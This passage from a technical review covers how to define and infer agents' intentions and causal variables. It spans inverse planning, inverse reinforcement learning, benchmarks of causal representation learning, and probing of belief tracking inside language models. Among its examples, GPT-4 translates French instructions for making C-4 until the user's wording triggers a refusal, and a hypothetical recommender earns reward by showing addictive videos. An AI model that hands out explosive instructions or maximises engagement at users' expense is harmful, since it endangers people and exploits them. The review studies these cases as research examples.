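
Ward and colleagues test the idea on an example in which Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with numbers invented here, that the payout is worth 100 to Bob, minus 10 for the trouble of starting a fire and 5 for his guilt about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 85 to him.

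| What happens whatever Bob does | Value to Bob of not starting the fire |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Alice loses her car | −5 |
| The insurer pays | 100 |
| Both | 95 |

Bob intends the payout, because he would be better off leaving the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of Alice's car is a side effect, since he would still prefer to set the fire if she were going to lose the car anyway. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also stop him, but guaranteeing the payout is enough by itself, so condition 2 excludes the car.

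The same calculation distinguishes intention from desire. If Bob would be mildly pleased to see the car burn and values its loss at 5 units, the fire is worth 95 to him, so a guaranteed payout of 100 would still stop him. He desires the loss of the car but doesn't intend it. If he hates Alice so much that he values the loss at 90, the fire is worth 180. A guaranteed payout (100) or the guaranteed loss of the car (90) wouldn't be enough to stop him, but the two together (190) would, so he intends both.

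These definitions cover what lawyers call direct intent. A court may also recognise indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends to kill the passengers. So Bob may be just as responsible for destroying the car even if he didn't directly intend to.

The answer is less clear when the harm is closer to the means. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If one variable stands for both, whoever diverts it intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables. When an encoder learns the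 variables, the intentions found in the model would therefore depend partly on the encoder.

What an agent intends also depends on the reference set of alternative actions. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working. If the alternative is a second job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

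### From variables to outcomes

A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the intended value of a variable as the one with the highest expected utility among those the agent considers possible. They concede that this sounds odd when that value is unlikely, since it implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars, rather than just hoping to.

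Ward and colleagues found a more serious problem with the highest-utility rule. Suppose a recommender algorithm receives reward when a user keeps watching, and it can keep the user watching by showing addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't cause but which gives it even more reward. The rule then implies that the algorithm intends the watch time from sleeping users but not the watch time it gets by showing addictive videos.

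Ward and colleagues' own definition fixes an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent's choice is needed to produce it, and it uses the smallest such set of circumstances. This excludes sleeping users, because they would "watch" whatever the agent chose. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision actually causes in its own model of the world. If a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian turns out to be the uncle.

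### Testing for intentions from outside

An observer rarely knows an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition: an agent intends an outcome if its policy would change if that outcome were guaranteed. This definition agrees with the original one if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and never chooses a policy over an equally good alternative.

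They apply it to two agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept heading for the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. The other agent had trained with coins in many places, and it changed course to get the coin. Both agents behave similarly when the coin is at the end, so telling their intentions apart requires an intervention.

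Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user's first message already mentioned a banana, but continued when it mentioned an apple.

In another trial that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Either way, the sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee. It is easy to intervene through a prompt but hard to change only the intended outcome, and these few conversations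 are demonstrations rather than measurements.

### Inverse planning

The robot can't always rearrange the world to test the person, so it may have to infer a goal from movements alone. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people do this by running a model of planning backwards:

1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out the value of each available action, treating the distance left to travel as a cost.
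3. Turn the values into choice probabilities with P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value). MacDermott and colleagues use the same kind of rule, and a higher β again means fewer mistakes.
4. After each observed action, update the goals with Bayes' rule, P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose the person could be heading for A or B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. At every step they can move towards one or the other, and a step towards their goal is worth one unit more than a step away from it. With β = 2, someone who wants A steps towards A with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and someone who wants B takes that same step with probability 0.12. One step towards A therefore raises the probability that the goal is A to 0.88. A second step towards A multiplies the odds by e² again, raising the probability to 0.98.

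Suppose a person takes one step towards A and then one towards B. If their goal is fixed, the two steps cancel out and the probability of B returns to 0.5. But people change their minds, and if there is a 10% chance of switching goals between steps, the later step counts for more and the probability of B is about 0.64.

Actions the person didn't take are also evidence. In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, a wall has a gap that offers a shortcut to B. Someone who walks around the wall is probably not heading for B, even though the same path would be the best route to B if the wall were solid.

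Three experiments compared four models with human judgments. In the first two, each with 16 participants, people watched a dot move through mazes and rated how likely each of three marked locations was to be its goal, either at its current position or at an earlier point on its path. In the third, 23 participants saw complete paths and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and the participants' judgments.

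| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the last move approached | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No model is best at everything, so "the goal" may need a different structure for different predictions. In the first experiment, the simple rule in the last row does nearly as well as the best model, because most paths head straight for something. The rule fails mainly when the latest moves are ambiguous but the earlier ones are clear.

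The correlations support inverse planning as an account of how people infer goals, but they don't show that people's inferences are correct. Participants were also told beforehand that the dots were intelligent aliens, and the first two experiments marked the possible goals with letters, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen isn't told what the possible goals are.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends the method to social goals, such as helping somebody up a hill or getting in their way. The observer has to infer one agent's goal from how its actions affect another agent's progress toward its goal.

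### Tea on the left, or coffee on the left

Baker and colleagues' models assume that the agent can see everything relevant, so its beliefs match its surroundings. Without that assumption, actions depend on two hidden causes, a desire and a belief. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and one is in the left cupboard and the other in the right. The observer doesn't know which the person wants or where the person thinks each one is. With all four combinations equally likely and β = 2 as before, steps towards the left cupboard give these probabilities:

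| The person wants | and believes it is on the | After one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Left | 44% | 49% |
| Coffee | Left | 44% | 49% |
| Tea | Right | 6% | 1% |
| Coffee | Right | 6% | 1% |

The observer becomes nearly certain that the person expects to find the wanted drink on the left. But the probability that the person wants tea is still 50%, and it would still be 50% after a hundred steps.

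This resembles the problem of the mixed lamp and cup variables. An encoder trained on such footage could learn a single variable for "heading left", which combines desire with belief and predicts the walk perfectly. This variable fails when somebody swaps the tea and the coffee in front of the person, because the person's belief changes but the desire stays the same, so the person heads right.

Knowing what the person has seen also helps. If the observer watched the person put the tea on the left that morning, one step left makes it 88% likely that the person wants tea. The person's reaction to a surprise can be equally useful. Someone who opens the left cupboard, finds only coffee and goes to the other cupboard probably wanted tea. Baker and colleagues sketch a fuller model in which beliefs depend on what the agent can perceive, but they don't test it.

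### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Some ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. In the inverse planning formula, doubling every value and halving β gives the same choices.

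Other ambiguities matter more. For example, a person may go to the left cupboard for the tea or for the view from the window beside it. An observer can tell which by moving the tea. More generally, if an observer could watch an optimal agent under every possible set of rules for what its actions do, only the harmless ambiguities would remain.

People aren't optimal, however, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this creates a worse problem. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A person who always fetches tea could be any of the following:

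- someone who likes tea and chooses well
- someone who hates tea and always chooses the worst option
- someone with no preferences who fetches tea regardless
- someone whose only reward is for doing, at each moment, exactly what they do.

It is tempting to reject all but the first as contrived and choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this doesn't help:

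1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The last two explanations in the list add only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest possible.
3. A realistic explanation has to state how strong each of a person's biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. It therefore contains information that the behaviour doesn't, and is longer.

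Steps 1 and 2 hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Step 3 is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as cultural differences in how people explain the same act. But even without step 3, we can't use simplicity to tell a preference from its opposite, because reversing both the rewards and the planner takes hardly any code. In the worked example, changing β from 2 to −2 lowers the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.12.

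The mistake could make a machine that acts on the inferred rewards perform badly. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

Yet people judge each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as a sensible preference or a mistake, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Baker and colleagues' choice rule makes such an assumption by treating every mistake as random, which can mislead an observer when mistakes are systematic. Suppose somebody moves the tea to the right cupboard and the person, who still wants tea, keeps forgetting the move. An observer who assumes that the person knows where everything is, and sees them take one step left on each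 of five mornings, will put the odds that they want coffee at more than 20,000 to 1.

One remedy is to model particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with short-sighted planning. They also cite a later method that starts with a planner that makes random errors and adjusts it to fit systematic ones. Another remedy is to ask the person, but talking is also behaviour, and relying on the answer means assuming that the person is sincere and knows their own preferences.

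### Networks that learn to predict agents

Inverse planning requires someone to write down the goals, costs and choice rule. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, on the behaviour of many agents in simple grid worlds. Some agents moved at random, some followed fixed algorithms and others had learned by trial and error. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), the network takes an agent's past paths as input, summarises the agent's character and mental state as lists of numbers, and predicts the agent's next action in a new scene.

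ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, then Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look in the basket when she returns. To predict such behaviour, ToMnet had to account for agents acting on outdated information. However, it learned this from agents in a grid world, which is much easier than learning from camera footage of people.

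A successor, ToMnet+, tries to infer an agent's social network from the agent's past paths and uses it to predict whom the agent will seek out. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* reports over 80% accuracy, though how impressive that is depends on how many targets the agent could choose from. The 2026 system by Kuhn and colleagues, described in the previous section, combines a learned network with the goal-based prediction used in inverse planning.

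The ambiguity of rewards also applies to these networks. A network can predict that a person will walk left without representing tea, coffee or a belief about either. It will separate desires from beliefs only if its training included situations where the two lead to different actions, or if its design favours the separation.

### Cause or summary

Bengio's hypothesis treats intentions as causal variables, so it should be possible to intervene on them. But Ward and colleagues define an intention as a relation between an agent's utilities, beliefs, options and policy, so changing an intention requires changing one of these.

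Suppose a host wants the person at the table to pull the cup closer. The host could serve salty crackers or say that there is a banknote under the cup. Either one sets W to 1 and moves the cup 30 centimetres if the lamp is on. But the person then drinks if given the crackers, and looks under the cup if told about the banknote. As with total cholesterol, setting W has a definite effect on one variable, the cup's position, but an ambiguous effect on what the person does next.

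Baker and colleagues describe the everyday view that beliefs and desires cause actions. The banana experiment seems to fit this view, because an instruction gave GPT-4 a new goal and its replies changed accordingly. A sceptic could argue that the instruction caused the change, and that "intention" is just a convenient name for the resulting pattern of replies.

On the sceptic's view, an intention summarises a policy. Rabinowitz and colleagues take a similar approach to prediction. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes them as saying that a model of another mind "should make little to no reference to the agents' true underlying structure". Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives the sceptic's view some support, because many combinations of rewards and planners fit the same behaviour, and we can't tell from that behaviour which of them, if any, is inside the agent.

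However, a summary can also be a cause, as the temperature of a gas is. Under causal abstraction, an intention is a legitimate causal variable if all the allowed ways of producing it have the same effect on the behaviour in question. W meets this standard for the cup's position if the crackers and the banknote are the only interventions allowed.

An agent's behavior can show an intention even if no separate part of the agent stores it. A planner that stores its goal in one place can behave exactly like a table that lists the right action for every situation. Switching the planner from tea to coffee takes one change, while switching the table may take thousands. Watching the agent fetch tea doesn't reveal which kind it is, so an investigator would have to look inside and try changing the goal.

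## How the methods perform on known physical and simulated systems

Most of the high scores in the previous sections come from data that researchers generated to fit their own method's assumptions. Under an identifiability theorem, a certain kind of training finds the variables if the data arise in a certain way. A simulator that meets this condition can test whether the training works, but not whether real cameras or cells produce data that way. For example, many theorems assume that the same scene always gives the same frame. A simulator can guarantee this, but two real photographs of an undisturbed table differ slightly in almost every pixel.

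Researchers usually don't know the true values of the variables in real recordings, so they can't score an encoder against them. A better test needs known variables and data that wasn't tailored to the method.

### A tunnel with five known inputs

Gamella, Bing and Runge designed such a test for *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The test uses a light tunnel, a long box with red, green and blue lamps at one end, a camera, and two polarising filters that rotate. A computer sets five inputs: the three colour levels and the two filter angles, θ₁ and θ₂. An encoder should recover these inputs from the camera's images.

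Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the colour levels until the camera overexposes. The filters multiply the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the filter angles and β₀ is a small leak. Aligned filters let the most light through, and filters at right angles let through only the leak. Turning both filters by 10° leaves this factor unchanged, so the separate angles are visible only in a faint halo of reflections from the filter frames.

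A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the five inputs in new images with an average R² of 0.976. On the data for the video method, it reached 0.914. These scores aren't a fair target for methods that learn without labels, but they rule out a lack of information in the images as the reason for poor results.

Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. Their choice was limited because many published methods lack public, well-documented code. They also repeated experiments from the original papers to check that their software worked. The "reproducibility problem" they report is therefore mainly that the methods don't work well on new data, even simple data, rather than that the original results were wrong.

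### The contrastive method and real images

The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues learns by distinguishing datasets with different interventions. Gamella and colleagues followed its assumptions closely, drawing the five inputs from a linear causal model with normal noise and shifting the average of one input in each intervention. They gave the method 60,000 real images, 10,000 for each of the five interventions and 10,000 without any.

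A simple neural network, trained on other photographs from the tunnel, then generated a synthetic copy of the data, with one fixed image for each setting of the inputs. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Score | Real images | Synthetic copy | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation coefficient (MCC) | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Structural Hamming distance (SHD) | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |

An MCC of 0.285 is low even for mixed variables. The mixtures u and v in the dimmer example scored 1/√2, or about 0.71, and any rotation of five independent variables with equal variances scores at least 1/√5, or about 0.45. The encoder therefore probably lost much of the information about the inputs, unless it stored that information in a strongly nonlinear form.

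Because Gamella and colleagues kept as many arrows in each learned graph as there were in the true one, each misplaced arrow counts twice in the SHD, once as missing and once as extra. The synthetic copy therefore led to one misplaced arrow per run and the real images to nearly four. The runs on real images also produced very different graphs. Across 54 combinations of training settings, the average SHD ranged from 6.0 to 8.7, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for the errors.

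They attribute this to sensor noise. The lamps control their brightness by switching on and off about 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in complicated ways, and the camera adds noise of its own. The filters change the relative strength of these two kinds of noise, so one can't describe the noise as draws from a fixed distribution added to a perfect image. Buchholz and colleagues assume a deterministic decoder, though they can extend their theory to simple additive noise. A method that has to detect small shifts in hidden variables may fail when noise blurs them.

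This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate noise, because the synthetic copy also smooths out some of the fine reflections. Adding realistic noise to the synthetic images would be a more direct test. Early attempts with the method also failed whenever the noise terms in the causal model for the inputs didn't average zero.

### Failures without noise

The other two methods did about as badly on the synthetic copy as on the real images, so noise can't be the main reason they did badly.

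A multiview method by Yao and colleagues compares different measurements of the same situation and tries to recover the inputs they share. One view was the camera image, which depends on all five inputs. Another combined the lamps' electric current with readings from light sensors in front of the second filter, which depend only on the colours. Two more views came from sensors that each measured one filter angle. Gamella and colleagues specified how much the views had in common rather than having the method learn it.

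Pairing the image with the current and light readings worked fairly well. In typical runs, the R² was about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. Pairing the image with an angle sensor should have been easier, because the sensor reading is almost a perfect copy of the angle, but the R² was only about 0.4. The sensor encoder learned to pass the reading on, but the image encoder did not capture the angle.

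The method recovered the colour settings even though different settings can produce nearly the same current and light readings, which breaks the theorem's assumption that each view determines its inputs. It failed to recover the angles, although the data there met this assumption. The image encoder was capable of finding the angles, since the same network trained with labels recovered them with an R² of 0.993. Gamella and colleagues suggest that colours are easier because an image already stores red, green and blue separately, but they stress that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

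CITRIS, the video method that uses labelled interventions, did worst. It was trained on 80,000 consecutive frames, with each step labelled to show which input, if any, had just been reset. The average R² between each learned group and its own input was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on synthetic ones, while the largest R² with a wrong input was above 0.6 in both cases. On Lippe and colleagues' own teapot videos, the average R² with the right variable was 0.96. Doubling the training time didn't help, and neither did specifying which outputs belonged to which input. Gamella and colleagues left out a step that selects the best model using true values, which a real user wouldn't have, but checks during training suggested that this made little difference.

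For these two methods, the cause may be the network design, the amount of data, the training procedure or a poor fit between the assumptions and the images.

### Limits of the tunnel test

The tunnel can test assumptions about how inputs become images, but not about how real causes affect each other, because the computer generated the relationships among the five inputs. In the data for CITRIS, for instance, a program made green follow red and blue follow green.

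The test is more informative when a method fails than when it succeeds. Gamella and colleagues argue that a general-purpose method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, while success would not guarantee that it works on more complex systems such as cells or kitchens. The argument about failure is weaker than it sounds, because a method could have trouble specifically with polarised light. The multiview results suggest that this can happen, since colours were much easier than angles. The test also covered only one method per family, so another method from the same family might do better.

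Gamella and colleagues corrected their paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues. They clarified that different inputs do give different images and fixed a statement about how to interpret the multiview scores. The corrections did not reverse their conclusion that none of the three methods consistently recovered the inputs.

### CausalVerse

Simulators can provide more variety than one machine. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) has 24 scenes, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in total. The scenes show people in rooms, physical processes, robot arms and city traffic, and each has between 3 and more than 100 known variables. In one scene, a cylinder rests on a spring. The cylinder's height and radius determine its mass, which together with the spring's stiffness determines how far the spring compresses.

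Chen and colleagues first trained four methods on three physical scenes without arranging the data to meet the methods' requirements. For example, one method needs 2n + 1 different views or settings to recover n changing variables, so five variables would require 11, but these scenes offered only four views or settings. The table gives averages over the three scenes, with R² computed for the variables as a group.

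| Method | MCC for single variables | R² for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient change (compares views or settings) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview (finds what views share) | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity (favours few dependencies) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Network trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Three of the four methods kept most of the information without separating it into the right variables. The clearest example is a scene in which light bends as it enters inky water. The contrastive method's outputs predicted the group of true variables with an R² of 0.97, but its MCC was only 0.38. A system could use such outputs to predict what a camera will show, but it would have much more difficulty predicting what happens if somebody changes only the ink, because no single output represents the ink.

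The comparison is fairer to some methods than to others. Chen and colleagues say that low MCCs are expected for the multiview and contrastive methods because these aim to recover groups of variables. But for the contrastive method they cite Buchholz and colleagues, whose theorem covers single variables and requires an intervention on each. The contrastive method's row is therefore weak evidence of how it performs in the conditions it was designed for.

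The methods did worse on video. In one study that used videos of a falling object and a robot arm, the best MCC among five methods was 0.25, and the R² for groups ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Chen and colleagues think the scores were low because the falling objects took up too little of the image.

The data broke the theorems' conditions, so these scores don't contradict the theorems. When Chen and colleagues generated about 40,000 new images of the spring with enough views, the MCC of the sufficient-change method clearly improved. Wrong information about the setting did far more harm than too little variety. In the images of people, incorrect room labels lowered that method's R² to −6.8, much worse than always guessing the average. People working with real data often can't check whether such labels are correct or whether the conditions hold.

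CausalVerse also has no sensor noise, the suspected cause of the contrastive method's failure in the tunnel. Its images of people follow invented causal links, such as one from gender to clothing, so those scenes test whether a method can recover a program's rules.

Other simulations gave similar results. Brehmer and colleagues' paired-frame method found the correct graph in their own robot simulation. When Ding and colleagues ran it on other scenes, its graphs had an SHD of 17 for a different simulated spring and 16 for CausalWorld, the robot-hand environment. But the methods they compared didn't all have access to the same information.

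### Does later work change the verdict?

Researchers have continued to use the light tunnel, but often for an easier task. *CDFM* (2026) infers causal arrows between variables that the tunnel measures directly, and reports strong results after training only on synthetic data. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how changing the red lamp affects a light sensor when both filter angles are hidden. Both receive the colour settings as numbers, so neither has to find variables in images, and their results don't show that the failures above have been overcome.

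Gene perturbation experiments are a more realistic application. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these experiments don't fit the usual theorems, which assume that interventions reach every hidden variable. A widely used dataset has about 284 perturbations but measures about 19,000 genes, and most of a cell's activity stays the same whichever gene researchers alter. The paper's method, PerturbedVAE, therefore separates background variables from those that respond. Training pushes the background variables of altered and unaltered cells to match, so the remaining variables have to account for the changes.

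On simulated data that fit its assumptions, PerturbedVAE reached an MCC of 0.86. For real cells, the true hidden variables are unknown, so Jiang and colleagues test whether a model trained on changes to single genes can predict the effects of changing two. PerturbedVAE made smaller errors than four earlier causal methods. Its R² was 0.987, but a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.984. Both scores are probably high because both methods predict the unchanging background correctly.

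An even simpler rule adds the effects of the two single-gene changes. Its typical error was 0.442, slightly lower than PerturbedVAE's 0.449, although it did worse on R². The rule contains no hidden causal variables, so predicting these double changes well is weak evidence that a model has found any. Jiang and colleagues note that the rule should fail when genes interact strongly. They also found several known biological links in the learned graph, such as one from the gene TP73 to CDKN1A. This is encouraging, but they say it is not a full validation.

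This pattern also appears outside causal methods. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple ones, and none of the seven did better. *Systema* found that predictions based on simple averages performed about as well as established methods across ten datasets. According to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, it is still unclear whether large pretrained models outperform simple ones, because some newer measures favour them.

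*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) argues that good results on real cells suggest the theory is still informative when its assumptions hold only approximately. Simple rules also predict well, which weakens this argument. These applications may be useful to biologists, but they don't overturn the evidence from the tunnel, where researchers could check the variables directly.

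### Agents in the test systems

The tunnel does contain one rule that looks like a goal. In the data for CITRIS, the second filter turns towards the first when blue is brighter than red and away from it otherwise, which tends to make the images bluer. But the rule is fixed, and the program would keep following it even if somebody changed the filters so that aligning them made the images redder. Like the thermostat, the program alone is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

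The robots and drivers in CausalVerse come closer to being agents with intentions. Its cars keep their distance and stop at red lights, but the variables Chen and colleagues describe for them are throttle, brakes, steering, direction and position. For the robots, they list joints, grippers and the objects to be moved. An encoder could recover all of these without representing where a driver is going or why a robot is reaching for a book.

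## Whether large language models contain such variables

Text is full of beliefs and goals, which hardly appear in the light tunnel or the simulators. A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and developers then tune it to follow instructions. Neither stage directly trains the model to represent causal variables, but a model that tracks what each character knows should be better at predicting the next line of a detective story.

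Text is also an easier source of such variables than pixels, because writers have already divided the world into cups, people and wishes. If a language model turns out to have a variable for someone's belief, that shows such variables can emerge without a causal objective, but not that they would emerge from camera frames.

### Reading a variable, changing it and matching it to a model

Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Nobody can see into the containers, and neither person watches the other. A model that follows the story should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, and "unknown" when asked what he believes is in the cup.

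Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that keep a long list of numbers for every token and add to it layer by layer. These numbers are the model's activations. The weakest evidence that they include a variable for Bob's belief comes from a probe, a small model trained to read a variable from the activations of a larger one. Researchers collect the activations x for many stories, label each story by whether Bob believes the cup contains coffee, and fit

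P(Bob believes it) = σ(w · x + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function. If the probe works on new stories, the information is present and easy to extract. The network may not use it, though. A probe could probably also detect that a story takes place in a restaurant, which has no bearing on the answer.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by intervening on its activations. They can add a multiple of w to the activations (steering) or replace some activations with those from another story (patching). If the answer about the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee", the altered activations affect the answer. But the intervention may simply make the word "coffee" more likely everywhere, regardless of what Bob knows.

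The strongest evidence requires a causal model of the steps the network is supposed to take. Researchers make the same change in the causal model and in the network, and check whether the two give the same answer. This method applies causal abstraction, with the network's activations as the detailed variables. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the answers agree.

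Often nobody knows which activations hold a variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the standard way to search for them, distributed alignment search:

1. Choose an invertible function φ, such as a rotation, that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. Assign a few coordinates to the variable.
2. Run the network on two stories, copy those coordinates from the second run into the first, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.
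3. Work out what the causal model would answer after the same swap.
4. Adjust φ by gradient descent so that the network gives this answer more often.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of stories.

### Steering beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes and steering on two small models. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The probes' task was to predict whether a statement about the milk was true according to Noor, and whether it was true according to an all-knowing reader.

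They trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. In Mistral-7B, probes on many heads could predict the reader's view. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later found similar belief information in a model that takes videos of a simple grid world as input.

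Zhu and colleagues then steered the models along the direction that represented "true for Noor, false in reality". The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |

Random directions had little effect. The useful direction also helped on related tasks, but it made some results worse. When Mistral had to infer a character's belief from what the character did, its accuracy rose from 22% to 38% for mistaken beliefs but fell from 91% to 73% for correct ones.

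Zhu and colleagues conclude that these representations are pivotal to the models' social reasoning. But steering may have produced part of the effect simply by making the models favour answers that contradict reality, whatever the character saw. That would raise accuracy when she is mistaken but lower it when she is right, which would explain why DeepSeek got hardly any more pairs of stories right. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that representations of other people's beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording shouldn't matter, while representations of the all-knowing view are fairly stable.

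### How a model looks up what Bob believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) went further and tested a complete causal model. The story of Bob and Carla comes from the paper's dataset, CausalToM. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered about 95% of such questions correctly, and 92% when the story also specified who could see whom. Most smaller models did much worse.

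The proposed mechanism works like a cloakroom. A guest leaves a coat and gets a ticket, and the same number goes on the hanger. In the network, the hanger's number is an "address", the guest's ticket is a "pointer", and the coat is the "payload". When a pointer matches an address, an attention head fetches the payload. The causal model uses this lookback twice:

1. The network gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object, and beer the first drink.
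2. At the word "beer", it stores the address "first character, first object" with the payload "first drink".
3. The question about Bob and the bottle produces the matching pointer at the end of the prompt, which fetches "first drink".
4. "First drink" then serves as a pointer itself and fetches the word "beer".

This also solves the binding problem from the grid-world experiments, because the ordering IDs keep Bob, the bottle and the beer together.

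In the most convincing test, the predicted answer differs from the answers in both unaltered runs. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". In another story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from this story into the original. If these activations held the word itself, the answer should become "tea". If they held the pointer "first drink", the network should look up the first drink of the original story and answer "beer".

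Copying any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying layers after 56 produced "tea". The network therefore appears to replace the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56. The copied activations couldn't have produced "beer" by pushing the output towards a particular word, because beer was not in the story they came from.

In some versions of the story, Bob sees what Carla does, so he knows about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this case, in which the sentence about Bob seeing Carla gets an address and later tokens get a pointer to it. They patched activations from a story with that sentence into one where Bob sees nothing. Patching the sentence alone changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the later tokens alone changed it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both did, as one would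 expect if a new address doesn't match an old pointer. It is less certain what the third lookback fetches, because two characters are too few to determine it.

Each experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, and the prompt spelled out when a character has a belief. The stories are also simpler than the Sally–Anne test because nobody changes a drink after it has been poured, so Bob can be right or uninformed but not mistaken. Without the sentence about seeing, asking what Bob believes is the same as asking what Bob did. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalizes to BigToM, the benchmark with Noor's story, where characters can be mistaken. The evidence for a belief-tracking mechanism is therefore good, but only for short stories that state the relevant facts explicitly.

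### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a broader kind of variable. They work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks which words a model's activations make it more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they compute

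J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

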